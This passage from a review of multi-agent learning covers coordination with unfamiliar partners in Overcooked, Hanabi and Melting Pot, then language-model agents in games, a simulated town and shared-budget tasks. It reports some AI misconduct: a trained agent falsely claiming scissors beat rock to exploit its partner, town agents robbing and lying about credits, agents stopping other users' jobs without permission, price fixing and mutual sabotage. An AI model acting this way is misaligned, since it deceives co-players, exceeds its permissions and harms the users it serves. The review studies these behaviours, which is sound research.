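Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned this kind of swap into a standard test. They trained several pairs of independent learners in the same game with the same algorithm, changing only the random numbers at the start. Every first player then played 100 episodes with every second player. If $\bar{D}$ is the average score of pairs that trained together and $\bar{O}$ is the average score of all other pairs, the proportional loss is

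$$R_- = \frac{\bar{D} - \bar{O}}{\bar{D}}$$

In the game with two lights, this is (1 − 0.5)/1, or 50%.

Most of the tests used laser tag, in which an agent gets a point for hitting the other twice, which sends the target back to a starting place. Agents see only part of the map. Other tests used a version of Gathering without the beam, and Pathfind, in which both agents get a point when both reach their destinations. The table shows the two agents' combined scores.

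| Game | Trained together | Strangers | Loss | Loss with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34% | 6% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.1 | 9.1 | 61% | 13% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.2 | 5.7 | 72% | 15% |
| Gathering | 147.3 | 146.9 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Pathfind | 108.7 | 106.3 | 2% | None |

(Lanctot and colleagues give the losses on the middle map as 62.5% and 8.2%, but their average scores imply the figures shown here.)

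The loss grew with the size of the map, as agents saw less of it and had to rely more on guesses about each other. Gathering and Pathfind had almost no loss, presumably because an agent can do well in them without anticipating the other. In laser tag, the loss probably arose because each player had learned to aim where its old rival tended to go. It wasn't a failure to help each other, since the players are rivals.

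The remedy was to train each agent against a mixture of policies instead of a single partner's latest one. The mixture started with random play and grew level by level. On the largest map, the loss was about 25% with three levels, 16% with five and 15% with ten. But in four of the five games, agents trained this way scored less with their own partners than ordinary independent learners did with theirs.

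### Cooking with people

Self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, has produced programs that beat the best humans at chess and Go. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why this success may not carry over to cooperation. In one example, a competitive agent plans for its opponent's best reply and expects a reward of 3. If the opponent makes a mistake, the agent gets 7. In the cooperative version, the agent expects its partner to help it get 8, but if the partner makes a mistake, both get 1.

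The researchers tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it on a plate. Both get the same reward for each delivery. They trained some agents by self-play, some within a population of learning agents, and some with a model that imitated recorded human play.

Sixty people then played in five kitchens, with each person paired with one kind of agent. The agents trained with the human model scored higher than both other kinds in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the other two.

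The self-play agents had learned habits that suited only partners like themselves. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one and waited beside it while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they moved as if everyone would go round in the same direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Some people learned to work around these habits, which may be why the self-play agents did less badly with real people than with a simulated person that couldn't adapt.

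Gessler and colleagues later measured how much of this problem came from clashing conventions. They trained ten self-play agents for each of the same five kitchens and swapped partners. They then trained another ten, still only by self-play, with more varied starting points. They repeatedly let the agents play with each other, saved every tenth situation, and started later practice games from those.

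| Kitchen | Own partner | Stranger | Own partner, varied starts | Stranger, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The researchers conclude that most of the loss in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar situations. This is convincing for Forced Coordination, where varied starts cut the loss from 31% to about 4%. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, agents with varied starts still lost about a quarter of their score with unfamiliar partners. Clashing conventions may also matter in these two kitchens, because cooks can go round in either direction.

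### Avoiding arbitrary conventions

If designers can't agree on a convention in advance, their agents can look for policies that don't need one. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained together in self-play settle on one of the nine. When they are paired with agents trained separately in the same way, they match one time in nine and get an average reward of 0.11. If every agent chose the tenth lever, they would always get 0.9.

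Their method, Other-Play, leads agents to the tenth lever. Let $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ be the expected reward of two policies together. Self-play maximises $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$, while Other-Play maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\right]$$

where $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as a shuffle of the nine equal levers. An agent that always pulls lever 3 now has a partner that pulls lever 3 only a ninth of the time. The tenth lever is never part of the shuffle, so the two agents can always meet there.

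Other-Play can't help if every good policy needs a convention. In the game with two lights, swapping the colours at random leaves the players with 0.5 however they use the lights. But if the first player could also give up 0.1 of the shared reward to show the animal itself, players trained with Other-Play would learn to do that, and strangers trained this way would get 0.9.

Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and they give each other a limited number of hints. The card colours are interchangeable, so the researchers shuffled the colours during training. They trained 12 agents with each of four methods. Two of the methods also trained agents to predict whether cards were safe to play or discard.

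| Training | Own partner | Stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with known partners are almost identical, so they can't be used to predict the large differences with strangers. In one pair of self-play agents, one used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but the other interpreted the same hint as "play your second card".

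Twenty members of a board game club also played with two of the agents, averaging 15.75 with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. Other-Play therefore helped with people too, but its agent scored lower with them than with other agents trained by the same method.

Other-Play requires the designer to know which relabellings leave the game unchanged. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) shows how to learn a wider class of relabellings for the method to use. Even with the right relabellings, two Other-Play agents can learn incompatible strategies. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives a two-round lever game as an example. After matching in the first round, the players can both repeat their choice or both switch. Either rule is optimal under Other-Play, but the players fail to match in the second round if one repeats and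 the other switches.

### Partners of varied skill

Another approach is to train an agent with many different partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, mixed pools of co-players led selfish agents to cooperate. In Overcooked, the aim is instead to prepare an agent for partners who already share its goal.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, called their version Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved each one before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end of training, which gave them 96 partners. They then stopped these partners from learning and trained a new agent to do as well as possible with all of them.

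To see what mattered, they also trained agents with only the 32 finished partners. The table shows how many soups each kind of agent and its partner delivered per episode.

| Partner in the test | Trained with all three stages | Trained with finished partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agent | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Both pools came from the same number of separate training runs, so the improvement was mainly due to less skilled partners. These partners stand still, get in the way and leave things in odd places, so the agent has to practise in situations that two experts would never create. This fits Gessler and colleagues' finding about unfamiliar situations.

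In a study with 114 people, agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play scored higher with human partners than agents trained by self-play or with a model of human play. People also preferred them as partners. The Fictitious Co-Play agents used both cooking pots about equally, as people do, while the other kinds of agent used one much more than the other.

The pool still contains only behaviour that arises in self-play. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where onion soup is the quickest way to earn rewards, so every partner in the pool cooks it. When a person wants to make tomato soup instead, an agent trained with this pool spoils that person's plan.

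### Training in many kitchens

Fictitious Co-Play no longer gives the best results. Carroll and colleagues had suggested that training in many different kitchens might make self-play agents better partners, because habits that suit one kitchen would be useless in the next. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) showed that it did in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. They trained agents by self-play in randomly generated kitchens, leaving out the five standard ones.

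In the standard kitchens, these agents scored higher with unfamiliar partners than agents trained in those kitchens by self-play or Fictitious Co-Play. They also outscored agents trained by E3T, a leading method that makes an agent's training partner partly random. In 100 new kitchens, the agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero.

The result with 80 people was more mixed. In two of the standard kitchens, agents trained in many kitchens scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play agents but lower than E3T agents, which had practised in the test kitchen. People still collided less often with the agents trained in many kitchens, and rated them more adaptive and less frustrating than the E3T agents.

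But varied environments don't always prevent conventions. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. Self-play agents trained with many goal positions handled new positions well with their own partners. When both the partners and the goal positions were new, they scored only about half as much as agents trained with the researchers' method.

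Zhang and colleagues' method for Overcooked combines varied partners with varied environments. They trained six partners by self-play in many kitchens and saved a copy of each at three stages of training. They then trained a new agent with this pool, also in many kitchens. The agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which requires anticipating the partner's next move. Agents trained without the prediction task scored clearly lower with unfamiliar partners.

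The trained agent adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation with two unfinished soups, it usually put its onion in the nearer pot if its partner was skilled and could be expected to help finish the soup. With a less skilled partner, it tended to choose the pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

When 73 people played with agents trained by six methods, this method scored highest. The comparison included Fictitious Co-Play and self-play in many kitchens but not E3T, the other leading method, so we don't know which of the two is better with people.

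### When only one partner knows the recipe

In the standard kitchens, both cooks see everything, so they have little need to communicate. Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens where only one cook can see which soup to make and wrong deliveries can lower the score. In one kitchen, that cook can give up points to press a button that shows the recipe to the other. Another has no button, but the cooks get a signal after each correct delivery and could use it to work out a code as they play.

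| Training | Button: own partner | Button: stranger | No button: own partner | No button: stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 | −55 | 145 | −81 |
| Self-play, varied starts | 156 | −17 | 161 | −55 |
| Other-Play | 122 | 4 | 121 | −3 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 64 | 46 | 35 | 6 |

Self-play agents invented codes, such as putting an ingredient on a particular counter, that partners they hadn't trained with didn't understand. Varied starting points helped much less than in the standard kitchens, so unfamiliar situations were no longer the main problem.

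Fictitious Co-Play did best with strangers. Its score was only a little lower with them than with known partners, but this is partly because it scored poorly with known partners. An agent that scores equally badly with everyone shows no drop, so researchers should report both scores. Zhang and colleagues didn't test their newer method in these kitchens.

Driving conventions can clash too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a case study in which two AI models had to react to emergency vehicles. The model trained on American driving rules pulled over to the right, and the one trained on Indian rules pulled over to the left. If an ambulance came up behind them while the American-trained car was driving just to the left of the Indian-trained one, they would turn toward each other, block the road and possibly collide. Each rule works when all the cars follow it, but cars with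 different rules may have no time to communicate which one they use. The case study shows that such failures can happen, but not how common they would be in traffic.

### Melting Pot

Most of these tests involve two partners with a common goal. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, extended the idea to groups of up to 16 agents, including rivals and agents in social dilemmas. Each test follows one rule:

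$$\text{substrate} + \text{background population} = \text{scenario}$$

The *substrate* is the place and its rules, such as the orchard and river in Clean Up. The *background population* is a set of trained agents that the tested agents have never met. The tested agents can practise in the substrate as much as they like, but only with each other. The researchers then put them in a *scenario*, which combines the substrate with a background population, and measure the average reward of the tested agents only. Each new background population makes a new scenario, so one substrate can provide many tests. The first version had more than 80 scenarios.

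Leibo and colleagues explain the kinds of scenario using the example of a self-driving car company that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. In *visitor* scenarios, the tested agents are the minority and often have to fit in with the background agents' conventions. In *resident* scenarios, they are the majority and have to cope with a few unfamiliar background agents. In a third kind, every agent is a copy of the same tested policy, to show what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

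The tests revealed weaknesses that didn't show in training. Agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often did worse with unfamiliar co-players than agents trained to maximise their own reward.

One likely reason is that teams divide up the work. In Hughes and colleagues' groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned the river and the others could pick apples. Melting Pot draws each tested agent at random from the trained population, so a test group may not have the right mix. Five places filled this way from such a group would include exactly two cleaners about 35% of the time and none about 8% of the time. Even with the right mix, selfish strangers could take the apples that the cleaners made possible.

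Melting Pot tests agents with new co-players but in familiar environments, as *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) points out. A good result therefore doesn't show that an agent could also cope with a new environment. Fictitious Co-Play failed in new environments when Jha and colleagues tested it.

### What a score among known co-players establishes

A high score among known co-players shows that the agents have learned the task and that their policies work well together, but any of those policies may still fail with other agents. The Hanabi results show that such scores can't even be used to rank training methods by how well their agents play with new partners.

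If self-play reaches an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, the learned policy will average at least its equilibrium score against any opponent. Cooperative games and most market and traffic settings have no such guarantee. For instance, the pricing firms in Calvano and colleagues' study at first lost most of their extra profit when they met rivals they hadn't trained with.

An agent's score with partners it never trained with also depends on who those partners are. Jha and colleagues point out that if every training run happens to teach agents to go clockwise, the agents will do well with each other even if they can't adapt to a partner who goes the other way. The researchers therefore also paired agents trained by different methods. Tests with people are necessary too. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the best method's agents averaged 22 points when they played with each other,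 but the agent chosen from them averaged only about 16 with people.

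## Do agents built on language models behave differently in different company?

A large language model starts with habits learned from a vast amount of human writing and from further training by its developer, whereas most of the learners in earlier sections started with none. To turn a language model into an agent, developers give it a written description of the situation (the *prompt*) and treat its reply as the agent's next action.

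Other agents can affect an agent built on a language model through its training, through what it reads, or through how people organise the group. In training, rewards change the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text. An agent with fixed weights can still adapt to what it reads about the others, but only while that text remains in its prompt or notes. A group of fixed agents may also do better or worse because someone has changed which users each agent serves or what information it gets. Only changes made in training count as convergence by reinforcement learning in the sense used so far. Experiments with fixed weights show how existing models behave together, but not what they would learn to do.

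### Training language models on each other

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models in three repeated two-player games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, with the actions labelled A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognise it. In another, the players divided hats, books and balls, which they valued differently. The third, Trust-and-Split, added conversation. In each round, both players privately received rock, paper or scissors, and each coin was worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchanged messages, and then each asked for some of the coins. If their requests totalled more than the coins available, they split the coins in proportion to their requests.

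The reported scores fit a supply of ten coins per round. If both players ask for all ten, each gets five, worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If only the player with the winning hand asks for coins, the average is 50. If one player always asks for ten and the other asks only when it has the winning hand, the first averages 52.5 and the second 25. Always asking for ten therefore raises a player's average by 2.5 and lowers its co-player's by 25, whatever the co-player does. This is a prisoner's dilemma with an unusually small temptation to defect. Wolfe and Plotkin's formula implies that a player would score higher by cooperating with any co-player whose reciprocity is above 0.1.

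Ordinary reinforcement learning still led to greed. The researchers trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves, with each agent learning from its own rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model at first earned more than two constant defectors would, then drifted down to their level. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told each other honestly which hand they had, and then both asked for all the coins. (The Llama and Gemma models did badly from the start in the two sharing games, so they had little cooperation to lose there.)

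Piche and colleagues then tried Advantage Alignment, a learning-aware method that requires little enough computation to use with large models. It favours actions that help the co-player when the agent's recent results have been good, and actions that hurt the co-player when those results have been bad. The table shows the average reward per round.

| Game | Two greedy agents | Two agents trained with Advantage Alignment |
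|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.0 | 2.96 |
| Hats, books and balls | 82.5 | 109.8 |
| Trust-and-Split | 27.5 | 41.6 |

Agents trained to maximise both players' total reward did even better with each other, averaging 49.9 in Trust-and-Split. But against greedy agents they earned only 17.5, while the greedy agents earned 50.6. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment fell much less far behind greedy agents, earning 26.2 to their 30.0.

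Advantage Alignment is not yet reliable. All the successful results come from one small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and two of its eight training runs still produced greedy agents. With Olmo 3, a model from another family, training broke down in all three runs. The method also needs information about the co-player's rewards during training, which a competitor might not share.

The choice of training partners mattered too. Each agent played some games against older copies of itself, and without them the average in the game with hats, books and balls fell to 82.7, about the same as for greedy agents. But agents that played older copies and used ordinary learning still became greedy in every run. This doesn't rule out Weis and colleagues' suggestion that language models could learn to cooperate in a mixed pool, since older copies of one learner probably vary much less than random fixed strategies.

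The best evidence that co-players shape what a language model learns comes from changing only the co-player. Piche and colleagues used ordinary training to train a Qwen agent in Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model whose weights they kept fixed. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen agent began to exploit the larger model. Sometimes it falsely claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model, set to reason only briefly, went along with this. When the fixed co-player was instead a reciprocal agent, trained with Advantage Alignment, that punished greedy requests, the learner learned to cooperate. Among copies, ordinary training in the same game produced mutual greed.

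### Fifteen days in a simulated town

Models with fixed weights can also change their behaviour as they learn about the agents around them. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put groups of ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The agents needed energy to survive, bought it with credits and voted on laws. They could also punch each other, steal credits and set fire to buildings, although the researchers told them that all of these were crimes. Memories, diaries and notes on relationships let the agents adapt to one another.

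Four towns used a single model each. The fifth had three Grok agents, three Gemini agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. The table shows the percentage of each model's actions that broke the rules.

| Model | Among its own kind | In the mixed town | Survivors among its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% | 10 of 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% | 0 of 10 |
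| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% | 10 of 10 |

Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's safety depends partly on the population around it. The drop for Grok is large, but the evidence for its cause is weak. The researchers say they ran each town "several times" but don't give the number, and the rates come from one run per town. They report that each town's general character was the same in every run but the numbers varied.

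The rates in the mixed town also depend on very few agents. The Grok agents broke rules 10 times in 2,277 actions, and one agent was responsible for nine of those. The Claude agents' rate rose from zero because one of them broke rules three times in the group's 8,168 actions. It threatened a Gemini agent once and robbed it twice, after the Gemini agent had burned down the Claude agent's home.

The Grok agents' roles could explain part of their drop. Some of the ten roles encourage trouble. The conflict mediator's instructions, for example, recommend physical confrontations. A Gemini agent had that role in the mixed town, where Grok agents filled only three of the ten roles. Akkil and colleagues reply that the risk researcher broke rules in 3.6% of actions when Grok played it but only 0.07% when Claude did. This shows that the model matters, but not that Grok behaves differently in different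 company. Comparing the same three Grok characters in both towns would be more informative.

The all-Grok town also died out within four days, so its rate covers only a short and violent period. Fights began within hours, and each attack tended to provoke another. A Grok agent in the mixed town may have had fewer attacks to respond to.

Akkil and colleagues instead attribute the improvement to a law-abiding majority that restrained the Grok agents. But they also say that the Claude agents in the same town lived among a majority that often broke the rules. In fact, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the town's 237 violations. Retaliation would explain both changes more simply, since the Grok agents may have had less to avenge than before and one Claude agent had more. An agent's neighbours would still affect its behaviour, but that wouldn't mean that agents adopt their neighbours' standards.

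Crime counts also leave out lies. In the all-Claude town, the researchers used credit records to confirm 18 cases of agents falsely telling others that they had no credits left, more than in any other town. They confirmed no lies by Claude agents in the mixed town. This is only weak evidence that mixed company reduced lying, the opposite of its effect on crime, because the suspected lies in the all-Claude town came from only about six episodes among ten agents. At that rate, we would expect about one episode from the mixed town's two Claude agents, so seeing none is unsurprising.

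### Altruists and egoists at a lake

Another way to vary a group is to use one model throughout and change the agents' initial attitudes. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, had agents fish in a shared lake. If $R$ is the stock left after a harvest and $K$ is the most the lake can hold, the stock then grows by

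$$rR\left(1 - \frac{R}{K}\right)$$

A half-full lake regrows by 5% of its capacity per round in the harsh environment, where $r$ is 0.2, and by 15% in the rich one, where $r$ is 0.6. Agents have to eat, so those that fish too little can starve. They can spend resources to punish each other, see how others are doing and vote on a rule for the group.

The first experiments used simple agents that followed fixed formulas and copied more successful neighbours. Altruistic groups lasted longest in the harsh environment. In the rich one, groups that were half altruistic and half selfish did best, because their members had a wider range of strategies to copy.

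Groups of language-model agents only partly followed this pattern. Each agent started with a short statement of its values, such as preserving the lake or catching as much as possible. In the harsh environment, altruistic groups of three larger models lasted longer than selfish ones, but smaller models soon emptied the lake whatever their values. In the rich environment, smaller models often lasted longer when they started out selfish, because altruists sometimes starved. Mixed groups did not consistently do best.

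The choice of model usually mattered more than the mix of attitudes. In the rich environment, the model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time and the mix for 2%. In the harsh environment, the figures were 6% and 2%, and another 11% depended on the combination of model and mix. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the language-model agents kept their initial attitudes because they only read about successful neighbours instead of directly copying their strategies. If so, results from learners that copy or train may not apply to models that only adapt to their prompts.

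### A new partner every round

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models cooperate when the rules make cooperation worthwhile. It placed six models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, and told every agent to maximise its own points.

The researchers compared a single round of play with several versions that changed the rules. Agents could play repeatedly with the same partner, or change partners every round and see the new partner's recent record. They could also let a mediator choose for them according to a published plan, or sign contracts that paid agents for certain actions. In the table, 0 is the average payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the average if everyone cooperates.

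| Rules | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Same partner every round | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partner every round, with the partner's record | 0.32 | – |
| Same, plus the records of the partner's past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The gain from repeated play was roughly half as large when partners changed every round, even though cooperation can be an equilibrium in both cases. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, the game continued after each round with probability 0.8. An agent that defects gains 1 immediately and can lose 1 in each later round, so a continuation probability above one half is enough to deter it. When partners change every round, the punishment has to come from strangers. The models punished strangers who had just defected, but they also cooperated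 less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no record.

Merrill and McAvoy's reinforcement learners did better with random partners, but they kept each partner for a whole repeated game, whereas in CoopEval a partner left after a single round.

The last column of the table shows an effect of the mix of agents that involves no learning. Tewolde and colleagues calculated what would happen if people gradually switched to whichever models earned more. In single rounds, this switching removed the few cooperative agents, mainly the older model GPT-4o. When the same partners played repeatedly, it favoured models that could sustain cooperation, so payoffs rose almost to the maximum. Whether selfish switching helped or harmed the group therefore depended on whether partners could respond to each other.

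### One agent each, or one for everyone?

The way people divide work between agents can affect the outcome even if the models stay the same. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares teams in which each user has a separate agent to a single *coordinator* that serves every user. In the main test, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget for using an AI service, which can't cover all their jobs. In one case, four users want 288 million tokens (the small units of text by which companies charge) but have only 100 million. Users explain their deadlines and the consequences of a late job, and the agents must decide which jobs to run.

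The table gives the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible, averaged over 25 scenarios (22 for Opus 5).

| Model | Coordinator | Team that can exchange messages | Team that can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. Among Sonnet 5 agents that could exchange messages, the share that ever took an action on the jobs fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, or from about 2.6 active agents per team to 1.6.

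The effect of adding a team lead suggests that poor coordination held the agents back more than their users' conflicting interests did. The lead was an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could start or stop jobs, and in others it could only give advice. Both kinds improved results for the Claude models at every team size, and leads told to rank jobs by value even beat the coordinator in teams of four and eight. If conflicting interests had been the main obstacle, advice alone probably wouldn't have been enough, because agents whose users stood to lose could have ignored it.

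This may not hold for every model. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Episodes with such interference usually had higher total scores than others in the same scenario, so behavior that raised the group's total could still hurt individual users.

The researchers had also told the leads to maximise total value, so the improvement might have come from this goal rather than from having a lead. A second test helps separate the two. Four agents each had to get a software fix approved before a deadline, but there weren't enough testing machines for all the fixes. Teams achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, compared with 92% and 93% for the coordinators. For any two fixes they completed, the teams did the more valuable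 one first only 19% to 49% of the time, no better than choosing at random. When every agent knew the priority order and a lead dropped the least important fix, teams reached 97%. Opus 5 agents who knew the order did about as well without a lead, so they had previously lacked a shared view of which fixes mattered most.

In another setting, a clinic, agents had to find urgent appointments for patients by moving routine ones. Opus 5 teams succeeded in about 81% of cases without messaging and in 70% with it. Many agents knew that a patient's case was urgent but still booked a later day. Clearer instructions to book the patient immediately and to act on information from other callers raised the success rate of teams with messaging to 95%. The coordinator succeeded in 84% of cases without the extra instructions, which the researchers gave only to teams.

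In the other setting, personal assistants placed group orders, and one user made a special request. Someone had almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent hadn't yet read it. The researchers reran episodes in which Opus 5 teams had failed to honour the request. With nothing changed, the teams honoured it 46% of the time. Letting only a lead place the order brought no real improvement (47%), since a lead can settle priorities but can't act on a message it hasn't read. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73%.

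### When every agent makes the same choice

Agents that share a model and a prompt can also fail because they are too similar. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave each of nine agents one last chance to submit a job. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. Server A had just recovered from a failure, but the official report still listed it as down. The researchers therefore showed every agent a record of a job that had succeeded there.

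The group could complete eight jobs, for example by sending seven to A and two to B. Instead, agents built on four of the five models sent nearly everything to A and completed about six. Agents built on the fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server and completed 4.88 on average.

Self-interest doesn't explain this. If eight agents choose A, the ninth has a 6/9 chance of success there but is certain to succeed at B, so all nine choosing A is not an equilibrium. The group optimum, with seven agents on A and two on B, is an equilibrium because no agent gains by switching. An agent on A has a 6/7 chance of success and would have only a 2/3 chance on B.

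Identical agents can't tell which two of them should choose B. If each chooses A independently with the same probability, they complete at most 7.40 jobs on average, when that probability is 0.74. Selfish agents in equilibrium would choose A with probability 0.81 and complete 7.29 jobs on average. Of the two jobs lost when everyone chooses A, about 0.6 is lost because the agents have no way to divide themselves between A and B, 0.1 because they are selfish, and 1.3 because each is almost certain to choose A.

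Ezaki and colleagues then added a number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt, without saying what it was for. The table shows the average number of completed jobs.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The last two columns use the same set of numbers and differ only in how the numbers are grouped. The overall share of agents choosing A barely changed, so the improvement came from differences within each group. In a related test, Sol agents never chose B if their number was below 0.7, but chose it two thirds of the time if the number was higher. Haiku agents ignored the numbers.

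Making the same choice doesn't always waste capacity. Suppose $n$ jobs remain, the servers can process $a$ and $b$ jobs per round, and there are $h$ rounds left. If every agent keeps choosing A, the group loses

$$\min\{n,\ h(a+b)\} - \min\{n,\ ha\}$$

This gives two lost jobs in the main test, and none when there are only six jobs or a second round. The researchers also found no loss in either of those last two cases.

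Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several other groups of similar agents. In one, 18 of 30 agents working on a game independently chose the same name for their copy of the code. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. In another experiment, agents competed to get jobs into a queue and flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

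In the last two results, the agents' similarity helps explain why they all acted the same way at once, but each agent also had an incentive to act that way. An agent does better by defecting in any single round, and an agent in a crowded queue probably gains by asking more often.

Anthropic also had groups of three to eight agents sell goods that cost each of them the same amount. When the agents could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't, they still matched each other's public prices to the penny. The agreements are clear evidence of price fixing, but the matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers of identical goods would also charge the same price if they were competing hard.

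Anthropic attributes the price fixing to the agents' similarity, but different models would have the same incentive to keep prices high that the Q-learning firms had. Similarity may still help keep prices high, since high prices didn't last when researchers paired a language-model agent with a Q-learner. But those two agents differed in both how they learned and what they had learned, so we can't tell from this how much two different language models would collude.

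Similar agents can fight when their instructions are incompatible. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. These instructions led the copies to sabotage each other's work, but models differed in how well they resolved the conflict. In 120 runs per model, 98% of the runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most of those with two older models ended by force or never settled.

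### Incentives, similarity or coordination?

We can tell these causes apart by asking what would fix the problem. If an agent would be worse off acting for the group's benefit, the problem is the incentives. If giving identical agents different inputs would fix it, the agents were too alike. If a shared plan or a message read in time would fix it, they coordinated poorly.

| Result | Most likely cause |
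|---|---|
| Language models become greedy after ordinary training | Incentives, since greed pays more whatever the co-player does |
| Models defect in single rounds in CoopEval | Incentives |
| Models cooperate less when partners change every round | Poor coordination, since cooperation can still be an equilibrium |
| Teams waste a shared computing budget | Mostly poor coordination |
| Nine agents leave a server underused | Similarity |
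| Agents defect together or flood a queue | Incentives and similarity |
| Sellers fix prices | Incentives, perhaps with help from similarity |
| Grok agents break fewer rules in a mixed town | Unclear, perhaps less provocation |

The greedy language models are the only entry in which training produced the behaviour.
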